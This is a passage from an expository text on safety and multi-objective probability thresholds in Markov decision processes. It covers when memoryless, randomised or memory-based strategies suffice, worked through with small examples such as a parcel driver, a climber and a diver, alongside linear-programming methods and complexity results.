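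In general v is the greatest solution, because the previous section's argument for v works for any solution w. If a strategy always picks actions attaining the maximum for w, and unsafe states are absorbing, the sequence w(s₀), w(s₁), w(s₂), … is a martingale: its expected next value always equals its current value. Hence, for every n,

w(s₀) = E[w(sₙ)] ≤ P(the run is in G up to step n).

As n grows, the events on the right shrink to the event that the run never leaves G, so that event also has probability at least w(s₀). Hence v ≥ w. The case w = v gives the optimal MD strategy from the previous section.

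The proof also covers strategies with memory, so any strategy that uses only v-maximising actions is optimal. This fails for reachability, where the courier could use maximising actions forever without reaching North.

Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, prove a version in which the expected next value of w only has to be at least the current value. Such a function, with w(s₀) ≥ p and w = 0 on the unsafe states, is a certificate that a given MD strategy stays safe with probability at least p. The certificate consists of one number per state, and checking it takes one inequality for each safe state.

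Iteration computes v from above. It starts with the function w₀, which is 1 on G and 0 elsewhere, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. The n-th function, wₙ, gives the highest probability of staying in G for n steps, so the values never increase or drop below v. Their limit solves the equation because a maximum over finitely many actions is continuous. Since v is the greatest solution, the limit is v.

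The martingale argument also works when there are infinitely many states. Kiefer and colleagues prove that if the controller has finitely many actions in each state, an optimal memoryless strategy for safety exists in every countable state space, even against an opponent. This is not true for reachability. In the ladder from the previous section, the controller had only two actions per rung and still had no optimal strategy.

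With infinitely many actions, a single safe state is enough to break the result. Suppose the actions in that state are a₀, a₁, a₂, …, and aᵢ leads to an unsafe absorbing state with probability 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ and otherwise changes nothing. A strategy that plays aᵢ₊ₖ at step i leaves the safe state with total probability at most

2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺³⁾ + … = 2⁻ᵏ.

For k = 10 it stays safe for ever with probability at least 1 − 1/1024, so the value is 1. But a memoryless strategy, even a randomised one, runs the same risk q > 0 at every step. It stays safe for n steps with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which tends to 0, so it stays safe for ever with probability 0. The proof above fails at the choice of a maximising action, because the supremum over actions is 1 and no action attains it.

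### Deleting actions when the threshold is 1

Since sure and almost-sure safety are equivalent, the case p = 1 is much simpler than any other threshold.

The algorithm starts with the safe states and all their actions. Each round deletes every action that may lead outside the remaining states, then every state that has no action left. The rounds repeat until one removes no state. Every earlier round removes at least one, so there are at most as many rounds as safe states, plus one. Only the possible successors of each action matter, not their probabilities.

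Let W be the set of states that remain. A strategy that starts in W and uses only the remaining actions never leaves W, so it is safe on every run. Conversely, a strategy that is safe with probability 1 never uses a deleted action. If it did, the run could reach a state deleted earlier, where every action may lead to a state deleted before that, and so on until the run leaves G. The strategies that are safe with probability 1 are therefore exactly the strategies of the smaller MDP, including those with memory and randomisation.

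An almost-sure safety constraint therefore doesn't require more complex strategies. If an objective has an optimal MD strategy in every finite MDP, it also has an MD strategy that is optimal among the almost surely safe strategies, because the smaller MDP is also finite.

Arvelo and Martins (2012), in *Control Design for Markov Chains under Safety Constraints*, set a stricter requirement. They look for the largest set of states that a memoryless strategy can keep revisiting forever without risk, as when a robot patrols an area. Their example has eight states, two actions and one forbidden state, number 4. Both actions in state 6 may lead to state 4, so state 6 is excluded, and states 1 and 8 each lose one action. State 3 also loses an action. That action carries no immediate risk, but it may lead to state 8, from which the run cannot safely return. Two separate groups of states remain, {1,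 2, 3} and {7, 8}.

To find these groups in general, Arvelo and Martins solve a convex optimisation problem. Its variables f(s, a) are the long-run frequencies of being in state s and taking action a. The flow into each state must equal the flow out, and the frequencies must be zero in forbidden states. Subject to these constraints, the method maximises the entropy, −Σ f(s, a) · log f(s, a). The slope of the entropy is infinite where a frequency is zero, so the solution gives a positive frequency to every state that can have one. The strategy then takes a in s with probability f(s, a) / Σ_b f(s, b), which makes it an MR strategy.

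For p < 1, no list of permitted actions describes the strategies that meet the threshold. Suppose one action has a 6% chance of leaving G, while another keeps the run where it is. With a threshold of 0.9, a strategy may use the risky action once, since 0.94 ≥ 0.9, but not twice, since 0.94² ≈ 0.88. Whether the action is acceptable therefore depends on how much risk the strategy takes elsewhere. If safety is the only aim, the v-maximising MD strategy is still optimal. If there is also a reason to take risks, such as a reward or a second safety set with its own threshold, the best strategy may have to randomise.

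### Every moment

The every-moment reading concerns the probability distribution over states at each step. Write μₜ(s) for the probability that the run is in s at step t, and σₜ(s)(a) for the probability that the strategy takes a, given that the run is in s at step t. Then

μₜ₊₁(u) = Σₛ Σₐ μₜ(s) · σₜ(s)(a) · δ(s, a)(u).

Once we fix the strategy, the sequence of distributions μₜ is not random. We require the sum of μₜ(s) over the states s in G to be at least p for every t. More generally, we can require μₜ to stay in any given set H of permitted distributions.

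Control theorists studied such requirements twenty years before Akshay and colleagues. In a system without chance, a safety requirement is a list with 0 for each forbidden state and 1 for each permitted one. *Controlled Markov chains with safety upper bound* (Arapostathis, Kumar and Tangirala, 2003) allows any number from 0 to 1 as an upper bound on the probability of being in that state. It characterises the memoryless strategies that keep every permitted start distribution within the bounds and, for a given strategy, the start distributions from which it stays within them. A follow-up, *State-feedback control of Markov chains with safety bounds* (2003), adds lower bounds and an algorithm with a limit on its number of steps.

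Both papers considered strategies that apply the same rule at every step. Wu, Arapostathis and Kumar then showed that strategies whose rule changes over time can succeed in cases where fixed rules fail (*On non-stationary policies and maximal invariant safe sets of controlled Markov chains*, 2004).

An example from Akshay and colleagues has three states, A, B and C. In A, action a stays in A and action b leads to B. The process always moves from B to C, and from C it moves to A or stays in C with probability 1/2 each. It starts in A with probability 3/4 and in B with probability 1/4, and the probability of being in B must be exactly 1/4 at every step. Since the process always leaves B after one step, a probability of exactly 1/4 must move from A to B each time. The strategy must therefore play b in A with probability (1/4)/μᵢ(A) at step i, where μᵢ(A) is the probability of being in A at that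 step.

| Step i | μᵢ(A) | μᵢ(B) | μᵢ(C) | Probability of b in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 5/16 | 1/4 | 7/16 | 4/5 |

In general, μᵢ(A) = 1/4 + 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾, and the probability of a is 1/(2ⁱ⁻¹ + 1). This probability tends to 0, not to 1 as the paper states, because in the limit the strategy must move all the probability mass in A to B.

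The example needs randomisation, as Akshay and colleagues conclude, because all the runs that start in A have the same history and a deterministic strategy moves either all of them to B or none. They also conclude that it needs infinite memory, but this is true only if the strategy depends on nothing but the current state and the step number. A machine with three memory modes can do the same job if it also records whether the run has ever left A. In A, it plays b with probability 1/3 at the first step and with probability 1/2 at later steps as long as the run has never left A. If the run has come back from C, it always plays b. At step 3, for example, runs that have never left A contribute 1/16 to the flow into B and runs that have just returned contribute 3/16, which is again 1/4 in total.

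A threshold is less strict than the requirement of exactly 1/4, since the probability of being in B only has to be at least 1/4, but no memoryless strategy meets it either. Suppose the strategy plays b with a fixed probability q. If q = 0, B is empty after one step. If 0 < q < 1, the probability of being in B tends to q/(3q + 1), which is less than 1/4. If q = 1, everything in A moves to B in the first step, which leaves A empty, so B is empty after the second step. A strategy that counts the first two steps can meet the threshold. It plays b with probability 1/2, then with probability 2/3, and always from then on. The distribution over A, B and C goes from (3/4, 1/4, 0) to (3/8, 3/8, 1/4) and then to (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), where it stays. So even with one safe set and one threshold, the every-moment reading can require both memory and randomisation.

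Akshay and colleagues prove that if some strategy keeps the distribution in H, so does one that chooses actions based only on the current state and the current distribution. Given a strategy that works, the new strategy randomises in state s at step i, using the frequencies with which the original takes each action across all runs that are in s at that step. This produces the same next distribution. If the same distribution occurs twice, the new strategy can repeat the choices it made in between forever. The controller can calculate the distribution in advance from the start distribution and the strategy, so it does not have to observe it.

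Finding such a strategy is much harder than computing v. Even in a Markov chain, where there are no actions to choose, no known algorithm decides in general whether the probability of being in a given state stays below a given bound for ever. Akshay and colleagues cite a proof that this is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, the problem of deciding whether a certain entry of Mⁿ is positive for every n, where M is a given matrix. It is a long-standing open question whether any algorithm can solve the Positivity problem.

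If H is a closed convex polytope, it is easier to decide whether some strategy can stay in H from at least one start distribution. If a sequence of distributions stays in H, the average of its first n terms is also in H, because H is convex. As n grows, the change that one step of a suitable memoryless strategy makes to this average shrinks to zero, so some limit of the averages is in H and is left unchanged by some MR strategy. MR strategies therefore suffice if the controller may choose the start distribution. In the example above, (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) is in H, and the MD strategy that always plays b leaves it unchanged.

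For a fixed start distribution, Akshay and colleagues look for an inductive invariant, a set of distributions that contains the start, lies within H and is closed under one step of the strategy. Suppose the three-state process starts in each state with probability 1/3, the strategy always plays b, and μ(C) must stay at or above 1/4. That inequality is not an invariant by itself, because (3/4, 0, 1/4) satisfies it and the next distribution, (1/8, 3/4, 1/8), does not. Adding μ(A) ≤ μ(C) repairs it. The next value of μ(A) is μ(C)/2, and the next value of μ(C) is μ(B) + μ(C)/2, which is at least as large. Moreover, μ(A) ≤ μ(C) implies μ(A) ≤ 1/2, and since the three probabilities add up to 1,

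μ(B) + μ(C)/2 = 1/2 − μ(A)/2 + μ(B)/2 ≥ 1/4.

To automate this, their algorithm fixes the number of linear inequalities, treats their coefficients and the strategy's probabilities as unknowns, and writes down the conditions the invariant must satisfy. Each condition must hold for all distributions in the set. Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, replaces this requirement with the existence of suitable non-negative multipliers. A solver for polynomial equations and inequalities can then look for a solution. If an MR strategy has an invariant with that many inequalities, the algorithm finds such a strategy and invariant. A variant also searches for strategies that depend on the distribution, but without this guarantee.

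*Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* (2024) extends this approach to the requirement of reaching one set of distributions while avoiding another. Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić (2025), in *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs*, extend it to conditions such as "infinitely often, the probability of being in B is at least 0.249". In the three-state process, always playing b meets this condition, since the probability tends to 1/4. They note that for such conditions, unlike for safety, a strategy based on the current distribution may not be enough.

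Janak (2025), in *Safety Constraints In Control Systems*, uses polynomials to enclose the set of all start distributions from which some strategy can stay within given bounds, and applies the method to swarms of vehicles. No strategy can stay within the bounds from a distribution outside the enclosure, but the same may be true of a distribution inside it. An invariant, by contrast, proves that a distribution is safe. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* considers limits on the entropy of the distribution, which are not linear. It shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best achievable limit to within a certain constant unless NP = RP, which complexity theorists consider unlikely.

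### Every visited state

Under the third reading, the action with the best chance of staying safe can be forbidden. Suppose one action leads to permanent safety with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a safe state from which the chance of staying safe is only 0.1. The overall chance of staying safe after this action is 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.91. A second action leads to permanent safety with probability 0.6 and otherwise straight to an unsafe absorbing state. With p = 0.5, the strategy must take the second action, because the first may lead to a safe state where the chance of staying safe is below p.

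MD strategies still suffice, and repeated deletion finds one. Each round computes v and deletes every safe state where v is below p. It then deletes every action that may lead to a deleted state, and every state that has no action left. Having fewer actions can lower v in the remaining states, so the rounds repeat until nothing changes. No strategy that meets the requirement can reach a deleted state, because its chance of staying safe would be below p there, or every action there may lead to another deleted state. In what remains, an MD strategy that maximises v has a chance of at least p of staying safe from every safe state.

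This reading places no demand on unsafe states. If it did, no strategy could ever risk entering one, because the chance of staying safe from an unsafe state is 0. The requirement would then be the same as almost-sure safety for every p > 0. One way to keep the demand on all states without this collapse is to let some runs violate it:

With probability at least q, the run visits only states from which the probability of staying safe for ever is at least p.

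This formula is nested because it contains one statement about probabilities inside another. It can be written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a standard language for requirements on random processes. In *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli (2026) study a fragment of PCTL that contains nested formulas. They prove that some of these formulas are not equivalent to any formula without nesting, so methods for ordinary safety objectives do not cover them.

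In the paper's main example, p = q = 7/12, and the start state offers a northern and a southern route. The northern route leads to permanent safety with probability 1/2, and otherwise to a risky state from which the chance of staying safe is 1/2. The southern route leads to permanent safety with probability 2/3 and to a bad state with probability 1/3. The northern route is safer overall, with a chance of 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4. But half its runs pass through the risky state, where the chance of staying safe is below 7/12, so it meets the inner condition with probability only 1/2 and fails the formula. On the southern route, every state before the final outcome has a 2/3 chance of staying safe, so the run meets the inner condition with probability 2/3, which is above 7/12 and satisfies the formula.

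An MD strategy is enough in that example, but not in general. No MD strategy works if the southern route instead leads in a single step to permanent safety with probability 0.7 and to a bad state with probability 0.3, with p = 0.72 and q = 0.6. Going north meets the inner condition with probability 0.5, which is below q. Going south gives the start state a 0.7 chance of staying safe, which is below p, so every run violates the inner condition at once. But if the strategy goes north with probability 0.4 and south with probability 0.6, the start state's chance of staying safe is 0.4 · 0.75 + 0.6 · 0.7 = 0.72, and the run meets the inner condition with probability 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 0.7 = 0.62. Memory would not help here, because the choice comes at the first step.

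Memory can be necessary as well. In this example, the same two routes divide at a state called the fork, and the run starts one step earlier. It goes straight to the fork with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a detour, which leads to the fork with probability 0.7 and to a bad state with probability 0.3. The thresholds are p = 0.6 and q = 0.35. From the detour, the chance of staying safe is at most 0.7 · 0.75 = 0.525, which is below p, so a run that takes the detour has already violated the inner condition. At the fork, that run should go north to maximize the start state's chance of staying safe, while a run that came directly should go south. The start state's chance is then 0.5 · 0.7 + 0.5 · 0.525 = 0.6125, and the run meets the inner condition with probability 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.35.

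A memoryless strategy has to treat both kinds of run alike. If it always goes south, the start state has a chance of 0.595, which is below p. If it goes north with probability λ > 0, the run meets the inner condition with probability at most 0.35 − 0.1λ, which is below q.

To find strategies for such formulas, Ohlmann and colleagues turn the requirement on whole runs into conditions on single steps. The controller keeps two numbers alongside the current state. The number c is a guaranteed probability of staying safe from here on, and d is a guaranteed probability of visiting only states whose chance is at least p. When it chooses an action, possibly at random, it also fixes the numbers cₜ and dₜ that will apply in each possible next state t. If it takes action a with probability σ(a), the local conditions are

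c ≤ Σₐ σ(a) Σₜ δ(s, a)(t) · cₜ if s is not a bad state, and c = 0 if it is;

d ≤ Σₐ σ(a) Σₜ δ(s, a)(t) · dₜ if c ≥ p, and d = 0 if c < p.

If these conditions hold at every point the run can reach, the guarantees are correct. The proof applies the martingale argument for v first to c and then to d. For longer formulas, the controller stores one number for each probability in the formula and one bit for each part that a state can satisfy or violate.

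The algorithm, a form of value iteration, computes for each state a set of pairs (c, d) that some strategy can guarantee. At the start, only states from which the run can stay safe with probability 1 have positive guarantees. Each round adds the pairs that the local conditions allow, given the pairs already found for the next states, and discards any pair that another one matches or beats in both numbers. The algorithm stops when the start state has a pair with d ≥ q. The resulting strategy uses the current pair as its memory.

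Every pair that the algorithm finds is achievable, but the algorithm may approach the best pair without ever reaching it. Suppose that at each step the run reaches permanent safety with probability 1/3, enters a bad state with probability 1/6, and otherwise stays where it is. The probability of staying safe is 2/3, but after n rounds the algorithm has only established that it is at least (2/3)(1 − 2⁻ⁿ). With a threshold of exactly 2/3, the algorithm would never stop. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a strategy after finitely many rounds if some strategy still satisfies the formula after every threshold is raised slightly.

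They tried the method on a robot that has to cross a 7 × 7 grid to a goal at the top without slipping over the edge. A wall divides the grid into two corridors, and the floor is more slippery on the left. They required the robot to avoid, as far as possible, any position from which its chance of staying off the edge until it reached the goal was below 0.6. Under the best strategy, the robot took the right-hand corridor and tried to keep to the fifth column. It was more likely to slip over the edge than under a strategy that used the left-hand corridor, but less likely to reach a position below the 0.6 threshold.

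The fragment leaves out "or" and statements about the next step alone. For safety formulas that include these, Ohlmann and colleagues report that nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide if a suitable strategy exists when strategies may use memory and randomisation. If only MD strategies are allowed, the question is decidable because there are finitely many to try, but it is NP-complete for PCTL as a whole.

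## Several probability thresholds at once

A driver delivering a fragile parcel can take either of two roads. The cobbled shortcut always gets the driver there on time but breaks the parcel with probability 0.4. The smooth road never breaks the parcel, but traffic makes the driver late with probability 0.4. The two safety sets are G₁ (never broken) and G₂ (never late), and the customer wants each to hold with probability at least 0.8.

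| Strategy | Never broken | Never late |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.6 | 1 |
| Smooth road | 1 | 0.6 |
| Fair coin | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two safety sets have different optimal MD strategies, and neither strategy meets both thresholds. If the driver takes the shortcut with probability λ, the parcel stays intact with probability 1 − 0.4λ and is on time with probability 0.6 + 0.4λ. The first threshold requires λ ≤ 1/2 and the second λ ≥ 1/2, so the driver must take each road with probability 1/2. Memory cannot replace randomization here, because there is only one decision. With both thresholds at 0.7, any λ from 1/4 to 3/4 would work, and with both at 0.6, the driver could take either road without randomizing.

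### When randomisation is necessary, and when memory is too

The same thing happens with rewards. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) studies MDPs in which every action carries several rewards, such as time and fuel. A percentile query is a list of constraints of the form "with probability at least αᵢ, the payoff computed from reward i is at least vᵢ". The paper considers seven payoffs: the smallest and largest reward in a run, the liminf and limsup reward, the long-run average, the discounted sum, and the sum until the run reaches a target.

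They show with one small MDP that all seven payoffs can require randomisation. The controller chooses between two loops and stays there for ever. One loop has payoffs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). Each payoff must be at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, so the controller must again choose each loop with probability exactly 1/2. A deterministic strategy fails one of the constraints because the MDP has no random moves and the strategy therefore produces a single run.

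The controller still has to randomise if the thresholds are weakened so that it only has to reach each of two dead ends with positive probability, although any λ strictly between 0 and 1 will then do. *Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives* (2026) adapts this example to a model in which the controller also chooses how long to wait before each move. There the controller has to randomise over waiting times, moving at once with probability λ and after a short delay otherwise. It never needs to randomise between two delays that lead to the same clock equivalence class, meaning that the model's timing conditions do not distinguish them.

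Some combinations of objectives require both randomisation and memory. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with two Büchi objectives. In state P₁, action a returns the run to P₁ and action b takes it to P₂, where it stays. The objectives are to visit P₁ infinitely often and to visit P₂ infinitely often, each with positive probability. A deterministic strategy again produces a single run, which satisfies only one of them. A memoryless strategy that plays b with positive probability almost surely leaves P₁ eventually, so it visits P₁ only finitely often, and one that never plays b never reaches P₂. If the controller instead tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b on its first visit to P₁, and plays a on every later visit, each objective holds with probability 1/2.

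This strategy needs only one bit of memory, to record that the toss has happened. It has the same effect as a mixed strategy that randomly picks one of two MD strategies, "always a" or "always b", at the start.

Two safety thresholds can also require both memory and randomisation. Suppose that in half of all runs someone drops the driver's parcel during loading and breaks it. The run passes through a state outside G₁ and then continues to the same junction as the other runs. A driver who knows that the parcel is already broken should take the shortcut, because there is nothing left to break. If he takes the shortcut with probability λ when the parcel is intact, then

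P(never broken) = 1/2 · (1 − 0.4λ) = 0.5 − 0.2λ,

P(never late) = 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · (0.6 + 0.4λ) = 0.8 + 0.2λ.

For thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, he can set λ = 0, so he needs memory but no coin. For thresholds of 0.45 and 0.85, he needs exactly λ = 1/4, so he needs both memory and a coin. A memoryless driver, who uses the same λ whether or not the parcel is broken, is on time with probability 0.6 + 0.4λ. He needs λ ≤ 1/4 to keep the parcel intact with probability at least 0.45, so he is on time with probability at most 0.7.

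Etessami and colleagues show that randomised strategies with finite memory are always enough for thresholds on ω-regular objectives. These objectives, which include safety, reachability, Büchi and parity, are the ones that finite automata reading infinite runs can describe.

### Joint thresholds, thresholds of 1 and disjunctions

"With probability at least p, the parcel is neither broken nor late" is instead a joint threshold, which bounds the probability that both conditions hold in the same run. A run that never leaves G₁ or G₂ never leaves G₁ ∩ G₂, so this is a single safety objective and MD strategies suffice. With the original two roads and no accident at loading, the joint probability is 0.6 under every strategy, including the fair coin.

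The joint threshold p is stricter, since it implies that each set separately has probability at least p. If the separate probabilities are at least p₁ and p₂, the joint probability is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. The fair coin attains this bound, with a joint probability of 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Randour and colleagues note that earlier work on long-run averages with several rewards bounded the joint probability, whereas percentile queries bound each probability separately.

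Intersecting the sets works for safety but not for reachability. A run can visit both A and B without visiting A ∩ B, which may be empty, and the courier who had to visit each of two customers once needed memory. Likewise, memory can help a controller who only has to respect at least one of two safety sets. Suppose that half the time someone has broken the parcel during loading, and the other half the driver sets off late with an intact parcel. If he remembers which happened, he can respect one of the two sets with certainty by taking the shortcut in the first case and the smooth road in the second. A memoryless driver does so with probability 0.8, however he randomizes between the two roads.

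MD strategies also suffice for several separate safety thresholds if they are all 1. If each of several events has probability 1, so does their conjunction. Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) use this in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* to replace any number of almost-sure safety requirements with a single one on the intersection of the sets. If only one safety threshold is below 1, the controller can first delete the actions that endanger the other requirements, as in the previous section, and then follow an MD strategy that is optimal for the remaining safe set. MD strategies can therefore fail for a conjunction of safety thresholds only when at least two are below 1.

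A strategy meets a disjunction of constraints, such as "G₁ has probability at least 0.9 or G₂ has probability at least 0.7", exactly when it meets at least one of them. The controller can therefore pick one constraint and ignore the other, so if any strategy meets the disjunction, an MD strategy does too. The requirement in the example before last was different because a single run had to respect G₁ or G₂, and the controller could decide which during the run.

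Every Boolean combination of thresholds is equivalent to a disjunction of conjunctions of thresholds, because the negation of a threshold is another threshold. For example, the negation of "G has probability at least p" is "the complement of G has probability more than 1 − p". Etessami and colleagues check the conjunctions one by one, and there may be exponentially many of them.

Such combinations can be used to verify a large system component by component. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) gives the example of a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver. The sender faces a collision with probability below 0.1. If that bound holds, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and if that second bound holds, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. Together these claims show that the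 whole system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7, without building the much larger model of all three components. The paper extends the method to models whose transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters.

To verify an "if so" claim, we have to rule out every strategy that satisfies the assumption and violates the conclusion. Such a strategy meets two thresholds at once, and checking only MD strategies can miss one. Consider the claim that any driver who keeps the parcel intact with probability at least 0.8 is late with probability at least 0.3. With the original two roads, both MD strategies satisfy the claim, because the shortcut fails the assumption and a driver on the smooth road is late with probability 0.4. But a driver who chooses between the roads with a fair coin keeps the parcel intact with probability 0.8 and is late with probability only 0.2, so the claim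 is false.

### A linear program for absorbing targets

Etessami and colleagues prove that if every target state is absorbing, memoryless randomized (MR) strategies suffice for any number of reachability thresholds r₁, …, rₖ, and linear programming finds such a strategy in polynomial time. The corresponding target sets T₁, …, Tₖ may overlap.

The variable y(s, a) stands for the expected number of times that the run takes action a in state s. There is one variable for each non-target state and each action available there. Let α(s) be 1 for the start state and 0 for all others. A run leaves a non-target state as often as it enters it, counting the start as an entry, so for every non-target state s

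Σₐ y(s, a) = α(s) + Σᵤ Σ_b δ(u, b)(s) · y(u, b),

where u ranges over the non-target states. Because targets are absorbing, a run enters at most one of them, and only once. The expected number of entries into a target is therefore the probability of reaching it, which gives one inequality for each target set:

Σ_{t in Tᵢ} Σᵤ Σ_b δ(u, b)(t) · y(u, b) ≥ rᵢ.

All variables must be non-negative. From a solution we read off the MR strategy that takes a in s with probability

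σ(s)(a) = y(s, a) / Σ_b y(s, b).

If the denominator is 0, the strategy never visits s, and any choice there will do.

Suppose a climber at a camp can try the west ridge or the east face. On the west ridge, she reaches the west summit with probability 0.4, injures herself with probability 0.1, and returns to camp with probability 0.5. On the east face, she reaches the east summit with probability 0.6 and injures herself with probability 0.4. The expedition ends when she reaches a summit or is injured. She wants to reach the west summit with probability at least 0.4 and the east summit with probability at least 0.3.

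Let x be the expected number of attempts on the west ridge and z the expected number on the east face. The program is

x + z = 1 + 0.5x,

0.4x ≥ 0.4,

0.6z ≥ 0.3.

The inequalities give x ≥ 1 and z ≥ 1/2, and the equation gives x/2 + z = 1. The only solution is x = 1 and z = 1/2. The climber therefore chooses the west ridge with probability 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 each time she is at the camp. Raising either threshold would leave the program without a solution.

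She could also toss a fair coin at the start and stick to the route it picks. Always trying the west ridge succeeds with probability 0.8 and always trying the east face with probability 0.6, so the fair coin also gives success probabilities of 0.4 by the west ridge and 0.3 by the east face. The MR strategy has to give the west ridge a higher probability because she chooses again after every retreat and may then pick the east face, from which she never returns to camp.

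The program is correct only if the expected numbers of visits are finite, but some are infinite under a strategy that circles forever among non-target states. Etessami and colleagues therefore first remove every state from which no target is reachable, such as the climber's injury. They then show that any MR strategy can be changed, without lowering any of the probabilities, to have a positive chance of reaching a target from every state, which makes the expected numbers finite. Discounted rewards avoid this problem because discounted visit counts are always finite. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger had already used such counts in 2006 to prove that MR strategies suffice for several discounted rewards.

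Strategies with memory cannot achieve more. Suppose some strategy achieves a vector r of probabilities that no MR strategy achieves. The vectors that MR strategies achieve form a convex set, because they come from the solutions of linear inequalities. A hyperplane therefore separates r from this set, so there are weights wᵢ ≥ 0 such that Σ wᵢrᵢ is greater than Σ wᵢxᵢ for every vector x that an MR strategy achieves. But the weighted sum of the probabilities is also the expected value of a single reward, received on entering a target and equal to the total weight of the sets that contain it. Some MD strategy, which is also an MR strategy, maximises this expected value, contradicting the inequality.

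To handle a strict threshold, such as "more than 0.3", we add a variable z ≥ 0, replace the right-hand side of the constraint with 0.3 + z, and maximise z. The strict constraint can be satisfied together with the others exactly when the maximum is positive.

### Targets that are not absorbing

When a run can continue after visiting a target or leaving one of several safe sets, we can no longer tell from the current state which objectives the run has already met or lost, as in the example of the driver at the junction. We can record this by adding one flag per objective to the state, which creates up to 2ᵏ copies of the MDP for k reachability or safety objectives.

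Etessami and colleagues then return to absorbing targets by adding an absorbing state s_R for each set R of objectives. The controller can move to s_R from any state where some strategy satisfies every objective in R with probability 1. Reaching s_R counts as satisfying every objective in R, and the linear program finds an MR strategy for the enlarged MDP. In the original MDP, the controller follows this strategy until it would move to some s_R, then switches to the strategy that satisfies every objective in R with probability 1.

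In the example with P₁ and P₂, the controller can guarantee either objective from P₁, so in the enlarged MDP it can move from there to either of two absorbing states, and the MR strategy chooses each with probability 1/2. In the original MDP, this choice means committing to "always a" or "always b", so the controller needs memory. For parity and other ω-regular objectives, the flags become the states of automata that read the run, and the rest of the method is unchanged. For a fixed list of objectives, the running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP.

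For safety, the method relies on a run almost surely either leaving the safe set or reaching a state from which the controller can stay safe for ever. This holds for the same reason as for reachability. From every other state, the run has at least a fixed positive chance of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps, whatever the controller does.

The number of copies is exponential in the number of objectives, and in general the controller needs that much memory. Here is a version of the example Randour and colleagues use to prove this. A photographer walks past ten statues, and at each one a fair coin decides whether he sees the front or the back. On the way home he passes them again and chooses which side to see. He must see both sides of every statue with probability 1, which makes 20 target sets. He therefore has to choose the side he has not yet seen, so he must remember all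 ten tosses, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory modes. Randomisation does not reduce this. If he has forgotten the toss for one statue and chooses the front with probability q, he misses the back with probability q/2 and the front with probability (1 − q)/2, and these cannot both be 0.

Randour and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a strategy can visit all of a list of targets with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of working memory, and complexity theorists believe that its hardest problems take more than polynomial time. The proof of hardness encodes logical formulas in which "for all" and "there exists" alternate. Chance sets the variables that follow "for all", the controller sets the others, and each clause becomes a target set that the run visits when one of its literals is true. For example,

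for all y there exists x such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)

is true, because the controller can always set x to the opposite of y. If the quantifiers come in the other order, the controller has to set x before chance sets y, and it visits both targets with probability only 1/2.

For each state in any of the target sets, the algorithm recursively checks whether the controller could visit all the remaining targets with probability 1 from there. It then checks whether the controller can, with probability 1, reach one of the states that pass before visiting any other target state. Each level of the recursion removes at least one target, so the depth is at most the number of targets. The resulting strategy needs memory but no randomization, since it follows an MD strategy between one new target and the next.

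Nested targets, where T₁ ⊆ T₂ ⊆ … ⊆ T_q, are much easier. The controller only has to remember the smallest target set visited so far, because that visit counts for all the larger sets. This takes q + 1 copies of the MDP instead of 2^q. Randour and colleagues obtain a polynomial-time algorithm whose strategies use memory linear in q.

Some memory is still necessary. Suppose a diver can attempt an easy dive, which succeeds with probability 2/3, or a hard one, which succeeds with probability 1/2. The competition ends after a failed dive or a successful hard dive. She wants to complete at least one dive with probability 2/3 and a hard dive with probability 1/3. She must start with the easy dive, since any chance of starting with the hard one lowers her probability of completing at least one dive below 2/3. She must then attempt the hard dive, which she completes with probability 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3.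 No memoryless strategy meets both thresholds, because it either risks the hard dive first or never attempts it. Randour and colleagues show that with n dives, the diver has to attempt all n in a fixed order.

### Percentile queries for the smallest and largest reward

These results settle percentile queries for two of the seven payoffs. The smallest reward in a run is at least v exactly when the run never takes an action with reward below v, which is a safety objective. The largest reward is at least v exactly when the run takes some action with reward at least v, which is a reachability objective. (We can attach the rewards to states instead of actions by adding extra states.)

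With a single reward, the sets for different values of v are nested. For example, suppose a robot's battery must stay above 20% with probability at least 0.9 and above 50% with probability at least 0.4. Every run that stays above 50% also stays above 20%, so the controller only has to remember which levels the battery has already fallen below. The memory is therefore linear in the number of constraints, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

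The strategy may still have to randomise. Suppose one route always brings the battery down to 30%, while another keeps it above 50% with probability 0.8 and otherwise drains it below 20%. The probabilities of staying above 20% and above 50% are 1 and 0 on the first route, and 0.8 and 0.8 on the second. Neither route meets both thresholds, but choosing between them with a fair coin meets both exactly, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4.

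With several rewards, the sets need not be nested, and the number of memory modes can grow exponentially. The table gives Randour and colleagues' results for the smallest and largest reward and their long-run counterparts. "Query" means the list of constraints.

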